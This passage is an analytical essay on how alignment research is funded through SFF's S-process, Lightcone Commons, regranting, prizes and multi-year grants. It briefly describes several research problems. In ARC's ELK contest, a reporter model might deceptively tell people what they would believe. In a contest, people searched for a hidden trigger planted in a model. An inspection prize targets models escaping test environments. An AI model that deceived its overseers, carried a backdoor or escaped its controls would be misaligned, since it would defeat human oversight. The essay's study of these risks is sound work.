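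The 2021 evaluator gives another reason not to credit the software with too much. In that round, it helped applicants to have a legible story of impact that fitted an existing category, easily recognised signs of competence, and connections to insiders. Groups that did several small, concrete things looked able to deliver, while those that had tried a few long shots and had nothing definite to show for them looked suspect. The evaluators were short of time rather than looking for the warm feeling that donors get from answering a fundraising letter, and some six- and seven-figure grants received remarkably little investigation. This is one person's view of a $9.6 million round, but it is close to the staffing explanation for Coefficient Giving's benchmarks, and the rounds have become much larger since. In 2026 twelve evaluators recommended an average of $5.3 million each. An evaluator who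 spent 100 hours on the round would have recommended $53,000 an hour, about three times the figure for a new grantmaker at Coefficient.

In 2025 SFF also began making some grants as matching pledges, which it pays only as other donors give. These pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of the recommended total, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in the calculation. MIRI had to raise outside money to collect $1.39 million of its $1.61 million from SFF. SFF sensibly hopes to make groups less dependent on a single donor, but to collect the pledges, applicants must appeal to the ordinary donors whom the S-process let them avoid. If those donors respond to concrete details as the people in the Oxfam experiments did, the benchmark team will collect its pledge sooner than the theorist. That is an inference, and the effect may be small for groups with loyal supporters.

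### What the donors kept

Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn for the main round of 2026. The two had expected to give between $14 million and $28 million. Manifund reports that SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. The freedom track directed $31.22 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million.

Applications closed in April and the recommendations came out on 30 September. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that helps run the process, admitted it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go through. The company had asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and some of its messages wrongly suggested that the organisations could approve or veto the grants.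 The company says their advice was never binding. It also doesn't want, it says, to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

On 3 October SFF publicly withdrew its grant recommendation for an alignment theorist. It said it had learned, after the announcement, of public statements by the theorist that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The donors would not pay the rest of the grant, though the theorist had already received an earlier, faster grant.

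The withdrawal shows that an S-process recommendation is only advice. Donors can decline to follow it and, according to the 2022 announcement, may also make grants the process did not endorse. But SFF attributed the withdrawal to the theorist's statements, not the research, so it is no evidence that the donors prefer legible work. It was also one case among more than a hundred. We could learn more from the applications that stalled earlier in the year, but their number and subjects aren't public.

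Donors probably have more influence at the start of the process than at the end. They choose the evaluators, and Tallinn publishes his priorities for applicants and evaluators to read. They also decide how much money each evaluator directs. In 2021 the evaluator with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least. In 2025 the three people on the freedom track directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million on the main track and $0.6 million on the fairness track. Part of the eightfold difference between the freedom and fairness tracks may be because fairness evaluators found little they wanted to fund, but Tallinn's own settings very likely contributed too.

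However, the totals suggest that the donors do listen to their evaluators. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, its main rounds from late 2022 through 2026 all exceeded their estimates. A donor who distrusted the evaluators' unusual choices could have stopped at the estimate, but Tallinn and Moskovitz gave more after seeing what their evaluators favored.

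### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the LessWrong forum, helped develop the S-process software and launched its own variant, Lightcone Commons, in July 2026. An earlier version, Lightspeed Grants, organised $9.62 million in funding in 2023. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, it was meant to give wealthy donors an alternative to funding friends and acquaintances, starting a foundation, or handing their money to a fund and having little idea where it went.

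The process described in Oliver Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), is based on two rules. Each participant funds what they value most, and when several donors want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much they are giving in the round. If donors giving $3 million and $1 million both want to support a $100,000 project, the first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. This removes an incentive to wait for someone else to pay first. It might also please donors in Duncan's model who want to make a difference personally, or it might annoy them because no donor can claim the whole project.

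Donors on the platform can follow one or more evaluators, bring their own, or ignore them all and choose projects directly. Before committing any money, they can read the applications and nearly all the evaluations, and simulate where their money would go. Lightcone Commons says that they can leave at any time. This should attract people who would never give money without control over how it is used. It also means that a donor who dislikes vague, slow projects can see three theorists on an evaluator's list and go elsewhere. Evaluators receive 2% of whatever donors allocate through them, so they also have a financial reason to recommend grants that donors will recognise as good. On the $45 million that the organisers expected from the first round, that would be $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of 15 evaluators, before any discounts for large donors.

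The same arrangement could help an evaluator with a record of finding good theorists early. Lightcone Commons keeps the evaluators' arguments so that donors can check later who was right. Donors may not wait five years to find out, particularly as the organisers are aiming for a round every month.

The platform is easier for an unknown applicant. Individuals can apply, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* requires only four sections, covering the work, the use of the money, the people and the logistics. Evaluators may also recommend someone who never applied. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four SFF rounds and is also an evaluator for the new platform, calls it "an urgently needed and excellent idea" in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). The need, at least, seems real. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, partly because its managers had found it institutionally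 awkward to make grants to individuals. The fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into the first Lightcone round.

### Giving individuals a budget

In regranting, a donor gives someone a budget to spend on grants, without the S-process's curves or simulation. The FTX Future Fund made the idea well known in 2022 by giving outside people budgets from which to recommend grants. Its money came from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the programme ended when the exchange went bankrupt that November. Good judgement by the regrantors could not protect the people they had chosen from this.

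Manifund, founded in 2023, publishes its proposals and lets regrantors make their own decisions, sometimes within days. By the start of November 2026, it had moved about $7 million to some 167 projects that year. One of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, leads the $500,000 Falcon Fund. The fund mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week. By late September, it had given $140,000 to five projects.

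The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs a larger programme. Around 40 people, whom it calls Speculators, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for Speculation Grants, which don't have to wait for an S-process round. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. They also largely determine which applications enter the main process. Under SFF's 2026 rules, the theorist, like any other applicant, had to win a Speculation Grant from at least one of them to be sure of consideration, and SFF says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant.

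The argument for regranting follows from the model of a busy grantmaker, in which theory ranked last because each proposal took 25 hours to judge, compared with five for a benchmark. A regrantor who already works on the same mathematics might need only five hours, which would remove theory's disadvantage. Smaller budgets also help, since a regrantor who spends 50 hours distributing $450,000 gives away $9,000 an hour, about half the rate of a new recruit at Coefficient.

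A good test of whether this happens would use a list of projects that a central funder declined and a regrantor then supported, with blind ratings from specialists. A few famous successes can't replace such a list. The obvious example is Timaeus, which began with money from four people on Manifund and is now part of Resolution. In SFF's 2025 round, it received $195,000 from the freedom track, $80,000 from the main track and $1,000 from the simulated average, so it looks like a project that needed champions. But Manifund doesn't say that any central funder had turned it down in 2023.

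SFF's 2025 list allows a cruder check, since it gives both the Speculators' grants and the amounts the evaluators later recommended. Seven of the 88 recipients had been promised or paid more by a Speculator than the evaluators recommended. The largest excess was at the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had been promised or paid $235,000, while the evaluators recommended $85,000. The seven excesses totalled $590,000, or about 8% of the $7.7 million in Speculation Grants to organisations on the list, and the evaluators would have supported the rest.

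That level of agreement is weaker evidence of the Speculators' judgment than it appears. The list leaves out anyone who got a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation at all, and those would be the Speculators' worst mistakes. The evaluators could also have taken the earlier grant as a sign of quality. And if the two groups agree on nearly everything, the Speculators may add little apart from speed. Speed helps a researcher who would otherwise wait until September for money, but it wouldn't correct a bias towards legible work.

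### Friends, conflicts and shared donors

The usual complaint about regranting is that people fund their friends. The 2021 evaluator saw the same thing in the S-process and gave three reasons for it. Insiders know that the money exists and how to ask for it, evaluators have already heard of them, and people trust those who seem familiar. None of this requires corruption. A regrantor who has watched a theorist abandon four bad definitions knows something a stranger couldn't learn from a proposal. Such knowledge may be the best evidence available for work with no visible results, but it doesn't help an equally good theorist who has no connection to a regrantor.

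Having many regrantors should reduce this problem, but only if they judge proposals differently. Suppose 40 people read a proposal and each has a 5% chance of liking it enough to fund it. If their opinions are independent, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If they all think alike, it stays at 5%. The same arithmetic applies to bad ideas. If each independent reader had only a 2% chance of funding a harmful project, it would get money 55% of the time. A donor who adds independent judges to help neglected theorists therefore has to accept more mistakes, and should probably make it easy for the other judges to object.

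Conflicts of interest are unavoidable in such a small field. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, both evaluated grants for SFF's main track in 2025. MIRI's money came almost entirely from the freedom track, so there is no sign that either of them helped to fund it. Strict rules also have drawbacks. The 2021 evaluator had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's application and believed that this had cost Lightcone a lot of money. If only a theorist's colleagues understand the work, a rule against funding colleagues could leave nobody to argue for funding it.

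Regranting and the S-process are weaker on follow-up. SFF's evaluators work part-time on a single round, and in 2021 they often relied on earlier impressions, including the results of previous rounds. A weak group that once received a grant could then keep receiving them, because each panel treated the previous panel's decision as evidence. Central funds have lapses too. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, published no narrative report on any grant it made after March 2024. But a regrantor with a day job has even less time to visit a theorist in the second year and ask whether the definitions developed in the first year proved useful. A donor could pay someone else to make these visits for a small part of the budget.

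None of these procedures does much to reduce donor concentration. Tallinn and Moskovitz paid for all of SFF's 2026 main round, and both are funding Lightcone Commons, where Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it. Soares and Mowshowitz are also listed as judges for both SFF in 2025 and Lightcone in 2026. A theorist turned down by one programme can try the next and might well find a more sympathetic reader. But a theorist funded by a Speculator, the S-process and Lightcone Commons could still lose most of that money if one or two people changed their minds.

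## Prizes for alignment research

Regrantors and S-process evaluators have to guess which projects will work. A prize lets the funder pay for finished research instead, so nobody has to predict whether a theorist's definitions will prove useful. But the theorist needs another source of income while doing the work.

### Who takes the risk

A grant funder pays first and loses the money if the research fails. A prize shifts that risk to the researcher, who may bear the loss even after doing good work if a rival does better. Grantmakers also have to choose a person and a plan, while someone offering a prize can ignore both but must define success, or at least say who will judge it.

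In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict who will succeed, when a solution is easy to verify, and when publicity adds to the reward. Mathematical proofs meet the second condition because they are far easier to check than to find. But Delaney doubts that anyone could describe a solution to the alignment problem, or even to a narrow part of it, precisely enough for a technical prize. Verifying a proof, for example, wouldn't show that the theorem mattered.

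There is decent historical evidence that prizes encourage invention. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. The prizes attracted many more entrants and seem to have raised the quality of patents at the time, without merely diverting inventors from other work. Medals mattered more than money. But winning a medal presumably helped manufacturers sell more ploughs, so medals may motivate alignment theorists less, since they have no product to sell.

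Money matters more to someone who has to live on it. For example, a researcher might spend a year on an alignment problem at a cost of $60,000, mostly in living expenses, for a 25% chance of winning a $320,000 prize. The expected winnings are 0.25 × $320,000 = $80,000, so the researcher would gain $20,000 on average by entering. The alternative is a job that covers living costs and leaves the researcher's savings unchanged.

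Someone with $15,000 in savings would run out of money after three months. Someone with $100,000 could finish the year, but three times out of four would end it with $40,000. Economists often model the dislike of such risks by measuring a person's wellbeing as the logarithm of their wealth. On that assumption, a researcher with savings of W dollars should enter only if:

0.25 × ln(W + 260,000) + 0.75 × ln(W − 60,000) > ln W

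| Savings | Entering feels as good as having | Enters? |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Cannot afford the year | No |
| $100,000 | $69,000 | No |
| $500,000 | $504,000 | Yes |

The break-even point is about $370,000 in savings. Only the richest of the three researchers enters, even though all three have the same ability and chance of winning.

To attract the researcher who has $100,000, the funder would have to raise the prize to about $1.5 million, at an expected cost of $381,000. If the funder instead pays $40,000 at the start, a prize of about $115,000 is enough, and the expected total cost drops to $69,000. That is only a little more than a full grant of $60,000, and the researcher still has a reason to want the project to succeed. The odds here are invented, and a researcher more willing to take risks would accept a smaller prize, but Delaney also recommends combining grants and prizes. However,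 the funder must decide who gets the $40,000, and so still has to predict which projects will succeed.

Waiting makes prizes worse for the theorist, who would need to cover five years of living costs. Delaney suggests that new AI philanthropists might prefer to pay later because their investments could more than double in the meantime. A commenter replied that delaying helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the researcher does. If both can double their money in a year, a prize of £2 million next year is worth only £1 million today. A theorist without savings may be paying credit card interest, so the delay costs them even more.

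### The contest on latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran a prize contest in January and February 2022 for theoretical work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In ARC's example, an AI predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show, and a "reporter" answers people's questions about the scene. Researchers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer. It might learn to translate the AI's knowledge honestly or to give whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies would produce the same answers until a thief stole the diamond and fooled the camera.

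Entrants could win a prize without solving ELK. Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training method qualified for $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already described, so that ARC would need a new one to defeat it. A promising idea that ARC hadn't considered could win $50,000. ARC also gave a total of $11,000 to four people for ideas they had proposed before the contest opened. These terms suited theory unusually well because they paid for informative failures, which might have included the theorist's discarded definitions.

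One winning idea, from Sam Marks, imagined a thief who puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The screen goes up faster with each attempt, until it appears between two frames and the viewer sees nothing odd. A reporter that imitates the viewer then switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", although this theft is almost the same as the one before. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the AI's internal state has hardly changed. ARC's counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump and training would penalise it.

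*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight of them shared $70,000. By the end there were 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Whether that was a bargain depends on how long people worked. If each proposal took 20 hours, ARC paid about $70 per hour of research, including the time spent on the 141 proposals that earned nothing. If each took 60 hours, it paid about $23.

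ARC was surprised by the number and quality of entries, and some contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they resembled one another more than it had expected. Of the 29 entries in its list of winners by approach, 16 shared the basic idea of training a reporter to be useful to another AI. Nobody won $50,000, which suggests that ARC saw no idea that was new and promising enough. Delaney warns that contestants waste effort by repeating one another's work in private. ARC tried to limit this by reserving the right to publish a common idea along with its counterexample, which later entrants would then have to overcome. It also wanted to teach people about the problem, so the repeated work wasn't all wasted.

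Judging the entries was difficult even for ARC, which had set the problem. An entry won a prize if defeating it took a substantial new assumption about how AI might work, and only an honourable mention if a simpler objection was enough. ARC admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes. A donor without training in the subject could not have judged the entries at all. The contest shows that a prize can still reward such work on a stated problem if specialists judge it.

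Several winners already had good jobs, as the savings example would predict. They included Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind. But entering a short contest is much less risky than working unpaid for a year, so students and people between jobs could enter too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found counterexamples to all the main kinds of proposal. Its next big step was a paper on a more basic question, how to formalise the presumption of independence, which is roughly the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC described this open problem as central to its approach to ELK. The contest got many people thinking about ARC's problem for a few weeks, but ARC did the longer theoretical work itself.

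Interest in an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, fell over its four rounds from 2017 to 2019, which drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong's history of the prize. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time. A funder who hoped to spend less on grantmakers by offering prizes would face the same problems.

### Prizes for benchmarks and inspections

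Most funders lack ARC's staff, so if they want a clear target, they have to choose one they can check. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and sponsored by Schmidt Sciences, accepted only benchmarks, so the team with 500 office tasks could have entered but the theorist had nothing to submit. It attracted nearly 100 entries and awarded $250,000 to eight of them, including three first prizes of $50,000 each, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

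The rules produced that tilt, regardless of the sponsor's tastes. A funder who announces a fixed target has to describe the winning work in advance, which is much easier for a test than for an idea nobody has had. The same applies to a $50,000 competition that Delaney mentions, in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked people to find a hidden trigger they had planted in a model. Anyone can check whether an entrant found it. But Delaney warns that research on models' internals may change direction within a year, so a prize for a particular method could end up rewarding work that nobody needs.

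SafeBench awarded one of its first prizes to Cybench, the cybersecurity test that Open Philanthropy's benchmark call had already supported. The prize may have brought Cybench attention, but it probably isn't why the benchmark exists. Delaney argues more generally that a prize winner might have done the work anyway.

SFF, besides its ordinary grants, is offering a much larger prize for a defined event. It will pay $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between AI companies, to look for risks that arise before a model's release, such as a model escaping its test environment or someone stealing it from the laboratory. 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, a report in the Chinese technology press, describes the three roles in each inspection:

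- An independent organisation with expertise in auditing AI starts and leads the inspection on the public's behalf. It cannot be a government body.
- A rival AI company works for the independent organisation as a contractor, supplying expert staff, computing power and its own AI systems.
- The company under inspection agrees to take part, so that it can improve its security and earn trust.

Jaan Tallinn is providing at least $5 million. He will add one dollar for every two that other funders contribute, up to another $5 million, so the full $20 million requires $10 million from them.

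A prize makes sense here because the funder can describe the event without knowing who could arrange it. The hard part is persuading two competitors to cooperate, and an auditor with good contacts may know a way to do this that no grantmaker would think of. SFF has also addressed auditors' need for money up front. Manifund reports that SFF will consider grants to support prospective inspections, and that organisations can ask in advance whether their plans would qualify. Without such help, a small auditor would have to hire lawyers and security specialists before knowing whether either company would allow an inspection.

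The prize is for security, however, and will do little for alignment research. It also shows the limits of choosing a target that is easy to verify. SFF can easily confirm that an inspection took place, but it is much harder to tell whether the inspectors could have found anything serious. Two companies that wanted good publicity could agree to a lenient inspection, and SFF would need experts to notice. The money is also probably too small to influence the companies, so it works mainly as an incentive for the auditor.

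Some outside scrutiny is happening without a prize. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes a September pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give independent evaluators desks in the company's offices and the right to publish their key findings. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the plan within hours. Inspection with a rival's help would go further by letting a competitor's staff look for weaknesses. SFF's prize is most useful if it pays for that kind of inspection rather than for access the companies would have granted anyway.

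### Judging the work afterwards

A funder who doesn't know what research to ask for can wait and reward work that turns out to be good. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which began in 2026, does this on a small scale. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Max Harms, who manages the fund without pay, argues in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) that researchers have neglected corrigibility because nearly all AI safety money goes to evaluations, the study of models' internals, and methods for controlling models that may be misaligned.

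Nobody has to apply for a prize. Harms reads new work on research forums and elsewhere, and anyone can suggest a candidate. The fund paid $27,000 in prizes in July and $48,000 in September, and hopes to pay more than $60,000 in December. The $75,000 paid so far would support the researcher in the savings example for 15 months.

The fund has also made $132,000 in grants. More than 100 people applied for about $2.5 million in total, and eight received money, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*. Many of the eight are newcomers, and Harms admits there is a good chance they won't produce much of importance. If the fund had offered only prizes, they would have had to pay for their own work to find out. Another grantee, Florian Dietz, has a record of good research but depends on grants as an independent researcher. Harms hopes that grants will get projects started and that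 prizes will then support the best of them, an arrangement much like the cheaper scheme in the savings example.

Judging research after it is done doesn't by itself remove a preference for legible work. Harms wants research that is "legible and relevant to the people making decisions about real systems". Theory that someone like Joe Carlsmith would find too esoteric is unlikely to get funding. This policy is reasonable for a fund that wants to influence AI companies, but it would exclude some of the work that retroactive prizes are best suited to reward. The largest grant, $35,000, went to a project that will build a benchmark and train models to be corrigible. But two people received $20,000 to spend eight weeks on a formal definition, which Harms was unsure they could make progress on.

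Researchers also have to guess what the judge will like. Harms believes that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, and three of the eight grants, with 44% of the money, went to projects that use this theory. This may be because people who admire his work are more likely to apply. He says that other approaches are welcome, and he gave $20,000 to a research group whose founder he was publicly debating. But someone deciding whether to spend an unpaid year on a rival theory would probably still notice the 44%. Several judges who disagree with one another would be more reassuring, but would take more expert time.

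AI could reduce the work of judging. For the grants, Harms first rated about three-quarters of the applications as not promising, then had a Claude model assess each one separately, as he explains in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*. Delaney suggests that a funder who pays later could use better models to help judge. Such help might matter most for theory, which takes the longest to judge, but researchers would have to trust the models as well as the judge.

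Even a small prize may attract other people to a subject. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examined over 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. In the five to ten years after a prize, topics associated with it produced 40% more papers than similar topics without one and attracted 37% more new researchers. Extra funding didn't explain the difference. The growth was stronger when the prize honoured recent work or came with money. Juries may pick topics that were about to grow anyway, and matching topics on their past can't fully rule this out. The result also may not apply to alignment, since a new fund's award has little of the prestige of an established scientific prize.

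The theorist's main problem is still the wait, because the Corrigibility Research Fund may no longer exist if the theorem arrives in 2029. Harms intends to reward work from earlier years if the fund continues, but says that its long-term future is not guaranteed. Researchers who lost promised grants when FTX collapsed have good reason to be wary of such intentions, so Delaney recommends holding prize money somewhere with very little risk of bankruptcy.

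A commenter on Delaney's article proposed judging work over a much longer period. The work done in each of ten years would go before a new jury every year for the following decade, and each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in the year under review. A theorem proved in the third year would go before juries in years four to thirteen, so it could win even if its importance took years to emerge. The scheme would cost $1 billion, more than half of what the field's listed funders expect to give in 2026. Researchers would still need a way to fund their work before winning a prize.

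Harms encourages arrangements in which an investor pays for research now in return for a share of any later prize. If the theorist had a 10% chance of winning $2 million, half of the prize would be worth $100,000 on average, and an investor might pay $60,000 for it. The theorist could then live for a year without savings. But to judge whether 10% was a sensible estimate, the investor would need to understand the mathematics about as well as a good grantmaker does.

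## Long-term, flexible funding for researchers

A prize leaves theorists to pay for the years of work before they prove a theorem. A patient funder would pay for those years in advance, expect most of the early definitions to fail, and let the theorist decide what to try next. The case for this approach comes mainly from research on how people behave when they could lose their funding over an early failure.

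### Why punishing early failure can backfire

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models someone who works for two periods and can use either of two methods. The conventional method has a known chance of success, p₁. Nobody knows the new method's chance, p₂. At first it looks worse than the conventional method, but a single success would make it look better. If E means an expected value and S a success in the first period:

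E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ | S]

Anyone who tries the new method and fails can go back to the old one, so trying it can be worthwhile even though it will probably do worse in the first period. If d is the gap between E[p₂ | S] and p₁, the new method is worth trying when:

E[p₂] ≥ p₁ / (1 + d)

Suppose a researcher can either run familiar experiments, which produce a useful result in 60% of years, or try a new approach. The new approach has a 45% chance of being sound. If it is sound, it produces a useful result every year; otherwise it never does. Here d is 0.4, so the new approach is worth trying if its chance of being sound is at least 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%. The table gives the expected number of useful results over two years.

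| Terms of the grant | Safe project | Risky project first |
|---|---|---|
| Two years guaranteed, free to switch | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Funding stops after a failed first year | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Two years guaranteed, no switching | 1.20 | 0.90 |

With guaranteed funding and the freedom to switch, the risky project is worth slightly more. If the funder stops paying after a failed first year, the safe project is worth more. The safe project is also better for someone who only wants to keep their salary, since it gives them a 60% chance of a second year instead of 45%. A guarantee without the freedom to switch doesn't help, because a researcher whose new approach has failed must spend another year on it.

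The advantage of exploring is small over two years because the researcher has little time to use what they learn. Over five years, the safe project would produce 3.00 useful results and the risky one 3.57.

According to Manso, a funder who wants exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay well for later success. Someone who starts badly and finishes well should earn more than someone who starts well and finishes badly. The funder should also give prompt feedback, and may need to promise to keep funding the work after a bad start, even if stopping would then look sensible. The threat of losing funding discourages exploration, but it also keeps people from slacking. Depending on which effect is stronger, a funder who wants exploration may do better with more threats or fewer.

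Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory experiment where participants looked for the best location for a lemonade stand. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80% of participants on the failure-tolerant scheme ended with the best location, compared with 60% on a fixed wage and 40% on ordinary performance pay. People on the fixed wage had nothing to lose by failing, but they did worse than those who could also gain from later success. A long grant resembles the fixed wage, so a funder might get more from it by adding a reward at the end, such as a retroactive prize, although this is an inference from a simple game.

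### The Howard Hughes comparison

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third, which won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. He later wrote that without strong data by the deadline, his NIH funding would have come to "an abrupt end".

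*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tells this story and asks whether different funding terms would lead more scientists to take such gambles. It compares scientists on ordinary NIH grants with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American non-profit that funds biologists at their own universities.

| | Howard Hughes investigator | Ordinary NIH grant |
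|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | A person | A project with set deliverables |
| Length | Usually five years at first, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| First review | Lenient about results | Unforgiving of failure |
| If not renewed | Two more years of funding to wind down | Funding ends |
| Feedback | Detailed, with annual meetings | Varies, with little between reviews |

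Howard Hughes investigators publish an average of 29 papers in the first five years but submit only their five most notable when they come up for renewal, so publishing many minor papers gains them little.

Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the institute was as patient as it claimed. The institute dropped 15.5% of investigators after their first term and 28.3% of the rest after their second. Better results raised the chance of renewal at the second review but had no clear effect at the first. That fits a lenient first review, but only about 11 people were dropped at that stage, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

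The researchers had no list of people who had narrowly missed a Howard Hughes appointment, so they compared the investigators with winners of five prestigious prizes for young life scientists. Juries similar to Howard Hughes's had chosen the winners, but the prizes were small, one-time awards, and the winners still depended on NIH grants. The researchers removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators in field, career stage, NIH funding and earlier successful papers, then compared how each group's output changed.

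| Outcome | Estimated effect of appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | +55% |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | +97% |
| "Flops" | +35% |

A flop is a paper that ranks lower for citations than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues regard the extra flops as a sign of riskier research, because an institute that merely picked talented people should not have produced more failures. But the investigators also published 39% more papers, so flops made up about the same share of their work as before, though this comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different methods. The increase in highly cited papers is more impressive, because the share of the investigators' papers that ranked among the most cited 1% rose by about 40%.

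The evidence that the investigators took up new topics does not depend on how much people published. The keywords on their later papers overlapped with those on their earlier papers about 10% less than in the comparison group. The keywords were also newer to science, and a wider range of journals cited the work.

### What selection and money could explain

The institute may have chosen scientists who were about to do their best work anyway. Its jury read their plans as well as their papers, and the investigators had been unusually productive just before their appointments. Matching scientists on past results cannot account for good ideas they have not yet published.

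Azoulay and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that selection explains the whole effect, though they don't rule it out. Universities nominate the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not simply apply. The two groups' research had also been about equally novel beforehand, and the juries for the early prizes were looking for the same sort of promise. The investigators pulled ahead only four to five years after appointment. This delay fits the idea that the new terms encouraged slower, bolder research, but it also fits the possibility that the jury had spotted ideas that needed four years to mature.

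Even if the programme did cause the improvement, the length of the grants may not have been the reason. Howard Hughes investigators also got more money, better feedback and more freedom, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. They may have attracted better students too. The 73 investigators in the original sample trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, or 1.13 each, against 0.23 in the comparison group.

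Studies of other kinds of patience suggest the same thing but are inconclusive. Manso cites one finding that companies innovated more when their investors tolerated failure, and another that they innovated more where labour law made it harder to dismiss employees. But tolerant investors may choose bolder companies, and countries with strict labour laws differ in many other ways. Azoulay and Greenblatt's more recent finding that NIH renewed risky grants less often supports the claim that ordinary renewals penalise risk, but it doesn't show how much a longer grant would help.

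The Howard Hughes result comes from biologists who already had laboratories and successful papers, so applying it to alignment research is an inference. The result is better evidence for giving five years of flexible funding to a proven researcher than to the theorist, who has no record yet.

### Three-year grants in alignment research

Some alignment funders already commit money for several years. In September 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended $28,675,000 over three years to FAR.AI. The grant is for a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. In the same year BlueDot Impact received $25,649,888 over three years for general support, according to Good Ventures.

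| Grant | Amount | Length | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, 2025 | $28.7 million | Three years | Research, fellowships and governance teams |
| FAR.AI, 2024 | $2.2 million | Three years | General support |
| FAR.AI's events and outreach, 2024 | $1.8 million | Two years | The named programme |
| FAR.AI's shared office, 2024 | $1.7 million | Three years | The named programme |
| BlueDot, 2025 | $25.6 million | Three years | General support |

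The smaller amounts come from Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* and Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*. Only 6% of the money in the four FAR.AI grants is general support, so most of it is long-term but not fully flexible. A named purpose can still be broad. A grant for "a larger research team" lets FAR.AI choose what the team studies, which is closer to a Howard Hughes appointment than to an NIH grant for a list of experiments. But funding for a named purpose is more restrictive than general support. If FAR.AI decided halfway through that governance work was a mistake, it would probably have to ask the funder before spending that money on mathematicians.

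The length of a grant also affects who will take the job it funds. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the organization's plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, and lists being able to offer long-term positions as one benefit of the new funding. Someone with a secure job at an AI company would have good reason to refuse a post that might end in twelve months.

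However, these grants don't show that funders will be patient with illegible work. *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* describes an approach that emphasises "tight empirical feedback loops", so its funders should see results early. FAR.AI also aims for "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" by 2028. A group can reasonably set itself such a target, but if the funder enforced it, researchers would have a reason to call ordinary results breakthroughs.

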